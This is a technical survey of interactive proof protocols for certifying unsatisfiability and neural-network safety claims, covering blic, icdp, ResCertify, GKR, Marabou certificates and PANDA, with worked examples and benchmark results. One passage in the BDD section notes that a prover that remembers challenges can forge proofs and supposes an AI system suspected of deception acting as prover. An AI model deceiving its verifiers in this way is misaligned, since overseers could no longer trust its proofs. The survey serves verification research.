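A prover that has already established that a formula is unsatisfiable still has most of its work left to do. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the standard protocol, which requires the prover to prove how many satisfying assignments the formula has, even though the claim is only that there are none.

A small construction shows that a sumcheck prover cannot avoid counting. Take any formula $\varphi$ with $N$ satisfying assignments, and add a new variable $y$ with the clauses "$y$" and "not $y$". The new formula is obviously unsatisfiable. If $y$ comes first, the honest prover's first message is

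$$p_1(Y)=N\cdot Y(1-Y).$$

For $\varphi=$ ($x_1$ or $x_2$), which has three satisfying assignments, the message is $3Y(1-Y)$. Anyone who can play the honest prover can therefore count the satisfying assignments of any formula. By Toda's theorem, such counts are enough to decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so the protocol demands far more of the prover than the claim seems to require. Being able to count is also enough to play the honest prover, because the prover can translate each sum it needs into a count.

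A prover that can only decide satisfiability can easily prove that a formula is satisfiable. It fixes the variables one at a time, checks at each step that the formula can still be satisfied, and ends up with a satisfying assignment. It appears to be an open question whether a different protocol would let such a prover prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. This is closely related to a question from Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's work on program checking in the late 1980s, which asks whether a user can check a possibly faulty SAT program's answers by running the same program on other formulas.

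### Measuring the prover against a solver

Since no prover is likely to be fast on every claim, researchers compare it with a program that merely finds the answer. Czerner and colleagues call a protocol competitive with an algorithm if there is a polynomial $q$ such that, on every input $z$ of length $n$,

$$\text{prover's time on } z\;\le\; q(n)\cdot T(z),$$

where $T(z)$ is the algorithm's own running time on $z$. If the algorithm settles a formula quickly, the prover must be quick on it too. The textbook prover fails this test against resolution, as the formula with "$x$" and "not $x$" shows.

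This measure suits a customer who has a company's server do the solving. Someone who solves and checks on one machine gains nothing, because the total work increases. A competitive protocol can also be useless in practice if the algorithm it matches is slow.

### Reusing a solver's decision diagrams

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) built such a protocol around binary decision diagrams (BDDs) in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*. A BDD stores a logical function as a flowchart. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for false and one for true, and every path ends at "true" or "false". All paths test the variables in the same order, and the diagram merges identical parts, so a function of many variables can have a small diagram.

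A BDD also describes a polynomial. If a node tests $x$ and its false and true branches have polynomials $u$ and $v$, the node's polynomial is $(1-x)u+xv$. For "$x$ or $y$" this gives $(1-x)y+x=x+y-xy$, the same polynomial that arithmetisation gives. No variable has a power above 1. The prover can evaluate the polynomial for any field values of its variables in one pass through the diagram, however many assignments the diagram covers.

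These polynomials also make the long sum unnecessary. If no variable is raised to a power above 1, a polynomial's value at the point $(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12)$ is the average of its values over all assignments. For "$x$ or $y$" this value is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$, and three of the four assignments satisfy the formula. A claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment becomes a claim that one polynomial is 0 at one point. In a finite field, $\tfrac12$ is the number that gives 1 when doubled, such as 51 modulo 101.

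A BDD solver builds diagrams for small parts of a formula and combines them until it has a diagram for the whole. The verifier works in the opposite direction, replacing the claim about the whole formula with claims about its parts, gate by gate, until only single variables remain. Multiplying two polynomials can create squares, so each gate needs degree-reduction rounds like those in the proof of IP = PSPACE. In these rounds the prover needs the polynomial at every stage of the reduction. Couillard and colleagues found that the solver already produces these polynomials as half-finished diagrams.

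For example, combining "$x$ or $y$" with "$x$ or not $y$" starts from the product

$$(x+y-xy)(1-y+xy).$$

The solver first splits on $x$. If $x$ is true, both parts are true, and if $x$ is false, the solver still has to combine "$y$" with "not $y$". This half-finished diagram has the polynomial $(1-x)\,y(1-y)+x$, which is what degree reduction in $x$ produces. The solver then splits on $y$, reduces "$y$ and not $y$" to false, and is left with $x$. Degree reduction in $y$ gives the same result. An ordinary solver discards the half-finished diagram because it isn't needed later. The paper's library, blic, records enough information to restore it.

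For a circuit with $n$ variables and $s$ gates, the verifier wrongly accepts a false claim with probability at most $4ns/|F|$ and does work proportional to $n^2s$. With 100 variables, 10,000 gates and a 61-bit prime, the error is below $2\cdot10^{-12}$. The prover's running time is proportional to the solver's. The protocol also handles quantifiers, and putting "there is" in front of every variable turns the count into 0 or 1, so the prime does not have to exceed $2^n$.

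Couillard and colleagues tested blic on 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with ten minutes for each, and it solved 96. Two solvers that produced certificates, PGBDDQ and DepQBF, solved 91 and 87, and CAQE, which produced none, solved 98. Proving the answers added about 2.8 times the time taken to compute the diagrams. The error bound never exceeded $10^{-8.9}$, about one in 800 million.

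The difference was larger on formulas about a domino-placing game. On the largest formula, blic solved and proved the claim in 25 seconds, exchanged about 140 megabytes, and needed one second of checking. PGBDDQ took 80 minutes and wrote a certificate of almost 8 gigabytes, which its checker took about an hour and a half to read. Part of this difference is because PGBDDQ is written in Python and uses a text-based file format.

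The experiments left out a competition track whose formulas have many variables, because BDD solvers do badly on such formulas. Arithmetic can also be a problem. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the BDD for multiplying two binary numbers grows exponentially under every variable order. A network with fixed weights multiplies its inputs only by constants, which is easier. But it then adds up hundreds of the results, and the BDDs may not stay small.

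### From formulas to running systems

*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, May 2026) applies the approach to model checking, which tests claims about systems that move from state to state, such as controllers. It describes a model checker that proves its answers interactively. On the 53 benchmarks the model checker finished within 15 minutes, solving and proving together took on average twice as long as solving alone. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds. However, the solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that produces no certificates.

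The prover also needs more memory than a BDD solver. A solver works from the inputs to the final result and can delete diagrams it no longer needs. The protocol starts from the final result, so the prover has to keep them all. To address this, a revised version of the protocol runs in the solver's order. Together with other improvements, this change reduced memory use 16-fold on average compared with building directly on blic.

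The verifier must trust the prover in this version, which is sound only if the prover keeps no information from one question to the next. The protocol reveals the random challenges before the prover has sent the polynomials they are meant to test, so a prover that remembers the challenges can forge a proof, as in sumcheck. Czerner and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a program that may be faulty but is not trying to deceive, especially if the verifier can inspect its code. It is a poor assumption for an AI system suspected of deception.

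### Why the usual arithmetisation fails for resolution

Modern SAT solvers don't rely on BDDs; they developed from resolution. The resolution-based protocol builds on an early ancestor of these solvers, the Davis–Putnam procedure of 1960. To eliminate a variable $x$, the procedure resolves every clause containing $x$ with every clause containing "not $x$", then deletes all the clauses that contain either. The result is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is. Once every variable has been eliminated, the formula is unsatisfiable if an empty clause remains.

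The intermediate formulas can be exponentially long, so the verifier never reads them. In each round it receives a polynomial in one variable, with random numbers in place of the others. It must be able to use this polynomial to compute what the elimination step would have produced.

The protocol uses polynomials that count violated clauses. True becomes 0 and false becomes 1, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The usual choice for literals is then $1-x$ for "$x$" and $x$ for "not $x$". Czerner and colleagues show with one formula why this choice fails:

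(not $x$ or not $y$) and ($x$ or not $z$) and (not $w$).

Its polynomial is $xy+(1-x)z+w$. Eliminating $x$ leaves (not $y$ or not $z$) and (not $w$), with the polynomial $yz+w$. For $y=1$, $z=0$, $w=1$, the first polynomial becomes $x+1$ and the second becomes 1. For $y=2$, $z=1$, $w=0$, the first is again $x+1$, but the second is 2. A verifier that has only $x+1$ therefore cannot tell whether the second polynomial's value is 1 or 2.

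The general case shows what is missing. Let $A$ be the sum of the clauses that contain $x$, with $x$ removed, let $B$ be the same for "not $x$", and let $C$ be the sum of all other clauses. The step should turn

$$(1-x)A+xB+C\quad\text{into}\quad AB+C.$$

As a polynomial in $x$, the left side has only two coefficients, $B-A$ and $A+C$, and these do not determine $AB+C$.

The remedy is to write "not $x$" as $x^3$. Since $0^3=0$ and $1^3=1$, this changes nothing for actual truth values, but the polynomial becomes

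$$Bx^3-Ax+(A+C).$$

It now has three coefficients, $a_3=B$, $a_1=-A$ and $a_0=A+C$, and the verifier can compute $AB+C=-a_3a_1+a_1+a_0$. In the example, the two settings now give different polynomials, $x^3+1$ and $8x^3-x+1$. Applying the rule to them gives 1 and 8, the correct values of $y^3z^3+w^3$.

Writing "not $x$" as $x^2$ would also separate $A$ from $B$, but it would make duplicate literals hard to remove. Resolution can leave two copies of a literal in one clause, and the procedure then has to remove one. The clause "$x$ or $x$" has the polynomial $(1-x)^2$, which contains an $x^2$ that would be confused with "not $x$". If "not $x$" is written as $x^3$, the verifier can remove duplicates by replacing $x^2$ with $x$, and both $x^4$ and $x^6$ with $x^3$. These replacements also remove clauses such as "$x$ or not $x$", whose polynomial $x^3-x^4$ becomes 0.

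### A run of the resolution protocol

The four clauses "$x$ or $y$", "$x$ or not $y$", "not $x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$" are enough for a complete run. With $s=y^3-y+1$, their polynomial is $(1-x)s+x^3s$. Eliminating $x$ gives four clauses in $y$ alone, with the polynomial $s^2$. Clean-up reduces them to "$y$" and "not $y$", with the polynomial $s$. Eliminating $y$ leaves one empty clause, so the last value is 1. The protocol goes through these steps backwards, modulo 101:

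1. The prover claims the last value, 1, and sends $y^3-y+1$. The elimination rule gives $1-1+1=1$, as claimed. The verifier draws $y=5$, where the polynomial is 121, or 20.
2. The prover sends $s^2=y^6-2y^4+2y^3+y^2-2y+1$. The clean-up rule turns it into $y^3-y+1$, which is again 20 at $y=5$. The verifier draws $y=2$, where $s^2$ is 49.
3. The prover sends $7x^3-7x+7$, the polynomial of the original formula at $y=2$. The elimination rule gives $49-7+7=49$. The verifier draws $x=3$, where the polynomial is 175, or 74.

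Finally, the verifier computes the original formula's polynomial at $(3,2)$ by itself. It gets $2-16-27+216=175$ and accepts.

In this protocol the prover shows that the number of empty clauses at the end is not 0. The procedure never removes duplicate clauses, so this number can be too long to write down. The prover therefore chooses a large prime that does not divide it and shows that the number is not 0 modulo that prime. A dishonest prover gains nothing from this choice, because a satisfiable formula leaves no empty clauses, so the number is 0 modulo every prime.

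A formula with $n$ variables takes $n(n+1)/2$ rounds. Each message is a polynomial of degree at most 6, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $3n(n+1)/q$ for a prime $q$. For 50 variables and a 61-bit prime, this bound is about $3\cdot10^{-15}$.

### What icdp gained and what it cost

Czerner and colleagues implemented both sides of the protocol in a program called icdp. They generated 108 unsatisfiable formulas from 15 families that are hard for many solvers, including pigeonhole formulas. Within 20 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory, icdp solved 79 of them, some with more than 50 variables.

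When the Davis–Putnam procedure alone took $x$ seconds, icdp's prover took about $15x^{1.15}$ seconds, so a one-second run became 15 seconds and a ten-second run about three and a half minutes. The verifier's speedup was much larger than this slowdown. It checked all 79 claims in about four orders of magnitude less time than a standard checker needed for the corresponding resolution proofs.

The amount of communication grew roughly as the fifth root of the size of the resolution proof. For a 10-megabyte proof, the messages totaled about 5 kilobytes. Czerner and colleagues suggest that a few kilobytes might be enough for a one-petabyte proof, but their fitted curve gives nearly 200 kilobytes. Both estimates extrapolate about eight orders of magnitude beyond the measured proofs.

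The prover's memory use grew with the square of the memory the procedure needs by itself, because icdp stores every intermediate formula for the backward pass. The fitted curve gives about 5 gigabytes for the prover when the procedure needs 100 megabytes. The prover could keep the formulas on disk or recompute them, but either would take more time.

The comparison with a modern solver is much less favourable. Czerner and colleagues report that kissat, which uses conflict-driven clause learning, is about five orders of magnitude faster than icdp's prover. The gap depends on the formula. According to their fitted curve, icdp needs about 7 seconds for a formula that kissat solves in 0.01 seconds, and 11 hours for one that kissat solves in one second. Most of the gap comes from the Davis–Putnam procedure itself, so a faster implementation of the protocol would not close it.

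Kissat also writes certificates, in a format called DRAT that is more compact than plain resolution. For the formulas in the test, the standard checker took at most 347 milliseconds to verify a certificate, while icdp's verifier took at most 0.2 milliseconds. A customer would hardly notice this difference next to the wait for the prover. The paper does not test LRAT, a related format that is faster to check, and acknowledges that icdp's advantage in checking time might disappear against it. Interactive checking should be faster for formulas whose certificates are enormous, but icdp cannot solve those formulas.

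The May article left open whether conflict-driven solvers have a competitive protocol. Its method requires a short sequence of steps, each transforming the whole formula in a way that a simple polynomial operation can reproduce. A conflict-driven solver instead learns clauses one at a time, often millions of them, in an order that depends on its search.

### Arbitrary resolution proofs with two provers

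*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial answer in November. It presents ResCertify, which can check any resolution proof, whichever solver found it. ResCertify encodes the finished proof as polynomials instead of following the solver's steps.

The encoding starts by numbering the clauses in the resolution proof. In the example above, the formula's four clauses are numbered 0 to 3. Clause 4 is "$x$", derived from 0 and 1, clause 5 is "not $x$", derived from 2 and 3, and clause 6 is the empty clause, derived from 4 and 5. One polynomial takes a clause number in binary and an assignment, and gives 1 if the assignment satisfies that clause and 0 otherwise. Two more polynomials record which two earlier clauses each new clause comes from. A proof with a trillion clauses needs only 40 bits for the clause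 number.

The proof is correct if these polynomials meet a few conditions:

- The first clauses are those of the formula, and the last is empty.
- Every derived clause refers only to clauses with smaller numbers, which rules out circular reasoning.
- No assignment satisfies both of the earlier clauses but violates the new one.

The verifier turns each condition into the claim that some polynomial is 0 everywhere, then reduces that claim with a protocol much like blic's. At the end, the verifier needs the value of each of the three proof polynomials at one random point.

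This last step requires a second prover. In blic and icdp, the original formula determines the final value, so the verifier can compute it. The polynomials in ResCertify record a solver's choices, which the formula does not determine, so a single prover could invent values to fit its earlier answers. The verifier asks a second prover, who has not seen the earlier exchange. The two may agree on a proof beforehand, but they must not communicate during the protocol. One prover is enough if it has no memory of earlier questions when it gives these values. The verifier must also test that the answers come from polynomials of low degree.

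In tests on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables, ResCertify exceeded the one-hour limit on only 16. On the larger formulas, its verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional checker for resolution proofs. The prover took about 150 times as long as picosat, the older solver that found the proofs. ResCertify does not include the low-degree test, so its verifier does not check that the prover's answers have the right form.

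ResCertify does not yet support the proof formats that modern solvers produce. Czerner and colleagues sketch an extension to RUP, a format that combines many resolution steps into one, but DRAT remains unsupported. They also warn that protocols with several provers protect against faults but not attacks, because the verifier cannot confirm that the provers are isolated. A customer could place two machines in separate rooms and cut their network connections, but would then have to trust that arrangement as well as the mathematics. No competitive single-prover protocol is known for general resolution or for conflict-driven solvers.

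### Protocols for network verifiers

Programs that verify neural networks mostly use branch-and-bound, which splits a claim into cases and bounds each one. No published protocol appears to match this method. In November, ResCertify identified no interactive protocols designed for automated reasoning except the BDD and Davis–Putnam ones and its own.

In principle, one can translate a quantised network into a formula and use the existing protocols. But ResCertify's largest test formulas had 250 variables, while the circuit of the 6-bit digit classifier has about 5 million wires.

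ResCertify's design suggests a more direct route. For a ReLU network, each case in a finished branch-and-bound search is a set of linear inequalities with no solution. A short list of multipliers proves this, because multiplying the inequalities by them and adding the results gives a contradiction such as $0\ge1$. The prover could number the cases and encode all the lists as polynomials in the case number. The claim that every list is valid would then be a universal claim about case numbers, which need only 50 bits even for $10^{15}$ cases. The prover's work would be roughly proportional to the number of cases, and the search has already gone through them once. The verifier would also have to check that the cases together cover all allowed inputs.

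As with resolution proofs, the network does not determine the multipliers, so the verifier could not compute their polynomials at a random point. It would need a second, isolated prover, or a single prover that commits to the polynomials cryptographically in advance. With the single prover, the protocol would be an argument.

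## What has been certified about real networks with these tools?

Two kinds of interactive proof can support the claim that a network has no violation. In a direct proof, the prover establishes the universal claim itself, as sumcheck, blic and icdp do for formulas. In a proof of a run, the prover shows that an ordinary verification program ran correctly and returned "safe". Almost all published results about real networks are certificates from verification programs or proofs of a run.

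A proof of a run shows only that the program answered "safe", and a bug in the program could have produced that answer. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that leading network verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that in competitions some of them have reported a property as proved when a counterexample existed. Separating the search from the checking reduces this risk. The large program searches for a certificate at full speed, and the prover then only has to show that a much smaller program accepts it.

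### Checking a computation layer by layer

The 2008 GKR protocol proves that an ordinary computation gave a certain result. It is doubly efficient, meaning that its prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier does much less work. For a circuit with $S$ gates, $d$ layers and $n$ inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in $S$ (Jin, 2024, *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*), and the verifier's time is $n$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $\log S$.

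Suppose the prover states the value of every gate. The verifier could start at the output, ask for the two values that feed into it, pick one at random and continue downwards. Jin shows that this fails because, in a circuit of depth $d$, the random path finds a single false value near the bottom with a probability of only about $1/2^d$. GKR therefore encodes each layer's values as a low-degree polynomial, so that one false value changes the polynomial at almost every point.

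Let $V_i$ be the polynomial for layer $i$, with the output as layer 0. Then

$$V_i(z)=\sum_{a,b} W_i(z,a,b)\;G\bigl(V_{i+1}(a),V_{i+1}(b)\bigr).$$

The polynomial $W_i$ describes the wiring and is 1 if gate $z$ takes its inputs from gates $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. $G$ is the gate's operation, such as $1-uv$ for "not both". Sumcheck turns a claim about $V_i$ at one point into claims about $V_{i+1}$ at two points. To stop the number of claims from doubling at every layer, the prover sends the values of $V_{i+1}$ along the line through the two points, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks this polynomial at both points and continues with one random point on the line. The last layer is the input, which the verifier knows.

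A circuit that multiplies 2, 3, 4 and 5 modulo 101 has $2\cdot3=6$ and $4\cdot5=20$ in its middle layer. Its output is $6\cdot20=120$, which is 19 modulo 101.

1. The prover claims the output 19 and sends $6+14t$, which is 6 at $t=0$ and 20 at $t=1$. The verifier checks that $6\cdot20\equiv19$ and draws $t=5$, where the polynomial gives 76.
2. The polynomial $2+2b+c$ encodes the inputs, where $b$ selects the pair and $c$ the number within it. The middle layer's value at $t=5$ is then the sum of $q(b)=(9b-4)(2+2b)(3+2b)$ over $b=0$ and $b=1$. The prover sends $q$. The verifier finds $q(0)+q(1)=-24+100=76$ and draws $b=3$, where $q$ gives 1,656, or 40.
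3. The verifier evaluates the input polynomial at $b=3$ and gets 8 and 9. Since $23\cdot8\cdot9=1{,}656$, it accepts.

This saves work only if the computation takes many more steps than reading its input. For example, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by the usual method takes about a billion multiplications, but the matrices contain only about two million numbers. The verifier also has to evaluate $W_i$ at random points without reading the whole circuit, which requires the circuit's wiring to follow a regular pattern.

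### When the run was exponentially long

GKR can keep the verifier's work small even for an enormous computation, provided that the computation is wide and not deep. For example, a program that tests a network on all $2^{30}$ settings of 30 input bits becomes a circuit with about a billion identical copies of the network side by side, plus 30 layers that combine their results. The verifier needs 30 more variables to number the copies, so its work grows modestly, but the prover has to evaluate every copy. Since the run covers every input, a proof of the run directly proves the universal claim.

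A branch-and-bound search has a similar shape if its cases can be checked independently. But a program that takes $T$ sequential steps may give a circuit with about $T$ layers, in which case the verifier saves no work.

Succinct arguments also handle long sequential runs. In Joe Kilian's 1992 version, the prover first rewrites the record of the run as a probabilistically checkable proof, a longer text in which any error in the record makes a sizeable share of simple local tests fail.

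The prover then hashes the text in pairs of entries, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value, the root, is left. It sends the root before the verifier chooses which entries to inspect. The prover then sends each chosen entry with the hashes that connect it to the root, so it can't change the text after sending the root. For a text with $2^{50}$ entries and 32-byte hashes, that is 50 hashes, or 1,600 bytes, per entry. In 1994, Silvio Micali showed how to use the Fiat–Shamir method to remove the conversation between prover and verifier.

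This construction works for any program, including conflict-driven SAT solvers, for which nobody knows a competitive single-prover protocol. But it is an argument rather than a proof, because a prover that can find two texts with the same hash can cheat.

With either method, the prover has to carry out all $T$ steps and then encode them, which takes at least $T$ time and usually many times more. So if a solver would need a thousand years to settle a claim, a succinct argument about that solver is no use.

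The same techniques can hide the record. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022), Ning Luo, Timos Antonopoulos and colleagues used such proofs to show that formulas are unsatisfiable. A solver finds a resolution proof in the usual way, and the prover then shows that every step is valid while revealing only the proof's dimensions. They tested the method on formulas from several sources, including Linux drivers and Intel cryptography code. The method keeps the resolution proof secret but doesn't make it faster to check, because the verifier's work still grows with the proof's length.

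### What network verifiers write down

Network verifiers have only recently begun to produce certificates for the answer "safe". In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to Marabou, a verifier that splits a claim into cases and solves a linear program for each. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could do this.

Their running example has two inputs, $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1, and two units, $v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2v_1)$. The output is $v_2$, and the specification says that it never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Three cases are enough:

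- If $v_1$ is inactive, $x_1-x_2$ is at most 0. But the input limits make it at least 1.
- If $v_1$ is active and $v_2$ is inactive, the output is 0, which is outside the forbidden range.
- If both are active, $-2(x_1-x_2)$ is at least 0. But the input limits make it at most $-2$.

Marabou records such cases as a tree. Each leaf that needs a calculation contains a list of multipliers that proves the contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the inequalities have no solution. The checker only adds, multiplies and compares numbers.

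Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. It found no violation for 113 of the 180 claims, and the certificates for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per claim. Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The check failed at 77 leaves across 16 claims, probably because of rounding errors. An exact solver, cvc5, then confirmed that every one of these leaves was contradictory, taking under 20 seconds for each.

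These certificates are far larger than the networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, and takes up about 50 kilobytes. If each leaf stores one 8-byte multiplier per unit, 13,000 leaves take up about 31 megabytes, not counting the intermediate results that Marabou also records. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificates as extremely large and presents algorithms that shorten them by 37% to 82% on average. Checking time falls by 30% to 88%.

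Duong and colleagues store much less in their certificates, listing only which units are active or inactive at each leaf, without multipliers. The checker therefore has to recompute the contradiction by passing each leaf to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. They adapted two leading verifiers, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, to write this format. In tests on 400 robustness claims about 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, the certificates averaged 95 leaves with the best configuration of NeuralSAT and 230 with αβ-CROWN, though a few had thousands.

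A short file in this format can still be slow to check, because several hundred units at a typical leaf can still be either active or inactive, and Gurobi may have to search through further cases itself. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports that some claims with small trees remained unchecked for this reason. Within a combined limit of 1,000 seconds for verifying and checking, NeuralSAT and the new checker settled 363 of the 400 claims, while Marabou and its checker settled 70. Part of this difference comes from the verifiers. Duong and colleagues also compared the checkers alone on 54 claims that Marabou had verified, and the slowest check took 38 seconds with their checker and 785 seconds with Marabou's.

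The two formats also require trust in different software. The new checker has only about 800 lines of code, but its users must also trust Gurobi. Marabou's checker needs no solver unless a leaf fails. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Marabou's checker rebuilt in a theorem prover so that the checker itself could be proved correct.

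In both cases the certificate applies to the network as the checker reads it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers generally read networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Two programs may therefore read the same file as slightly different networks.

### How PANDA certifies a network with secret weights

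Checking any of these certificates requires the network's weights. A hospital may be unable to share them, because they can leak information about the patients in the training data. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, August 2026) presented PANDA, a system designed to prove local robustness without revealing the weights. PANDA proves that CROWN, the bounding method that tracks how units depend on the inputs, was run correctly.

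CROWN replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a unit's sum $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the upper line runs from 0 at $z=l$ to $u$ at $z=u$. The lower line is either 0 or $z$. CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines, until only the inputs are left.

For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and let the output be

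$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Both sums lie between $-2$ and 2, so the upper line is $(z+2)/2$. Substituting it for both units gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}=x_1+2\le3.$$

The true maximum of $y$ is 2, but interval propagation gives only $y\le4$. CROWN can prove that $y$ stays below 3.5 but not below 2.5, although both claims are true. Branch-and-bound would prove both by considering four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units.

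The prover in PANDA first runs CROWN in integer arithmetic and keeps the whole trace, including the lines for every unit, the limits for every layer and all the matrices from the backward pass. It then commits to the weights and the trace with a short value that fixes the data without revealing them. The prover can later open the commitment at a single point by proving the value there of the polynomial that encodes the data. PANDA therefore needs no second prover, unlike ResCertify, but its proofs are arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

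Most of CROWN's work consists of matrix multiplications, which PANDA checks with sumcheck. If $C=AB$, the polynomials that encode the three matrices satisfy

$$C(r,s)=\sum_{k}A(r,k)\,B(k,s)$$

at every point $(r,s)$. The verifier chooses the point at random. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, $k$ has ten bits, so ten rounds reduce the equation to one value of $A$ and one of $B$. The prover opens its commitments at these points.

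Some steps are not sums or products. CROWN uses the upper line where a matrix entry is positive and the lower line where it is negative, so the prover must show that it separated the positive and negative entries correctly. For this, PANDA uses a public table that lists every possible number with its ReLU. A lookup argument, which uses GKR, proves that all the committed pairs appear in the table. In a breakdown for a three-layer ReLU network, lookups took 66 of the 107 seconds of proving time, commitments took 16 and matrix multiplications took 9. Most of the rest was ordinary calculation.

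### Four points instead of an interval

The prover also has to show that its lines lie above and below the activation function. This is easy for ReLU, where the upper line must agree with ReLU at $l$ and $u$ and the lower line must be 0 or $z$. Smooth functions such as tanh are harder, because a line could lie above the curve at every tested point but cross it between them.

Zhong and colleagues use the S-shape of these functions. The gap between a line and the curve can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where their slopes are equal. Tanh and sigmoid have any given slope at no more than two points, $z_1\le0$ and $z_2\ge0$, so it is enough to compare the line and the curve at four points.

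However, $z_2$ may lie beyond the end of the interval, where the line is allowed to fall below the curve. Revealing whether it does would leak information about the weights. PANDA avoids this by testing a product. For an upper line $h$ and activation function $\sigma$, it requires

$$(u-z_2)\,\bigl(h(z_2)-\sigma(z_2)\bigr)\ge0.$$

If $z_2$ is inside the interval, the first factor is positive, so the line must not be below the curve at $z_2$. If $z_2$ is outside, a line below the curve there makes both factors negative and still passes. For example, for tanh between $-1.5$ and 0.2, the line through the curve's two end points has slope 0.65, and the curve has the same slope at $z_2=0.68$. At that point the line is at 0.51 and the curve is at 0.59, so the product is $(-0.48)\cdot(-0.08)\approx0.04$ and the line passes. The test can reject a few valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues prove that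 it accepts every line CROWN chooses.

### What the secrecy costs

The largest networks in the experiments classify handwritten digits and have three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, with 2.9 million parameters in total. All times are averages on one processor core, and the layer counts include the output layer.

| Network | Proving | Checking | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
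| 4 layers, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| 4 layers, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

For the four-layer ReLU network, proving takes about 510 times as long as running CROWN, and checking takes about 22 times as long. The proof is also larger than the network, whose weights fit into about 12 megabytes at 32 bits each. PANDA is therefore useful only when the weights have to stay secret, and a customer who is allowed to see them should download them and run CROWN.

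Checking the proof is slow relative to running CROWN because CROWN is fast. It runs in polynomial time, so the verifier has no exponential search to skip. Checking could be faster than the calculation if the calculation took hours, but the prover would then need far longer. At PANDA's ratio of proving time to calculation time, an hour of calculation would take about three weeks to prove.

The code that produced these times does not yet keep the weights secret, because it uses simpler versions of the cryptographic components that lack zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect the zero-knowledge versions to increase proving time by only a small constant factor, and they warn against using the current code to protect confidential weights.

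### How far a PANDA proof reaches

Each proof covers one input and its neighbourhood. Proving the four-layer ReLU network robust around all 10,000 images in the standard test set for handwritten digits would take 26 days on one core and produce 170 gigabytes of proofs. Images outside these neighbourhoods would still have no guarantee.

PANDA is also limited by CROWN's loose bounds. In the experiments, CROWN certified 54 of 100 claims about a network that sorts medical queries by risk, but only 3 of 100 about a network that distinguishes human-written from machine-written text. The remaining claims could be false, or they could be true but impossible to certify with CROWN's bounds, and PANDA cannot prove anything about them.

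Rounding creates a more serious gap between the proof and the network. PANDA represents most numbers with 14 bits and rounds down whenever it changes the scale. An upper bound of 1,000.7, for example, becomes 1,000, and the network's true output may be slightly higher. The proof shows that the prover followed the rounding rule, but not that the rounded result is still a bound. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established soundness even for the quantised network, let alone the original one.

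Their evidence on this point is empirical. PANDA's final bounds differed from CROWN's by an average of 0.01% for the four-layer ReLU network and 6.33% for the tanh network. PANDA also confirmed every claim tested, but CROWN had already certified all of them, so the experiments could not show how often PANDA accepts a claim that CROWN would reject. A claim that holds by a wide margin is probably safe from these errors, but there is no proven limit on their size.

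### Other systems that keep the network secret

FairProof, which Chhavi Yadav and colleagues published in 2024, is PANDA's main predecessor. It is designed to prove fairness, but the same method works for robustness. FairProof goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive units, so its proving time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

On a network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, Zhong and colleagues measured a proving time of 66 seconds for FairProof and 35 seconds for PANDA. FairProof's proof was 19 kilobytes and took 0.02 seconds to check, while PANDA's was 4 megabytes and took 1.2 seconds. On the smallest digit classifier, with 20 units in its hidden layer, FairProof finished none of five attempts. Four ran for over an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite part of FairProof because its developers never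 released the code for it.

Azkaban, another system from 2026, addresses PANDA's rounding problem. It proves a run of DeepZono, which also tracks how bounds depend on the inputs as it propagates them through the network, and adds an analysis that provably accounts for rounding errors. Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA proves faster and produces much smaller proofs. A regulator who needs a guarantee would still have good reason to prefer Azkaban, at least until PANDA gains a similar analysis, which its developers suggest as future work.

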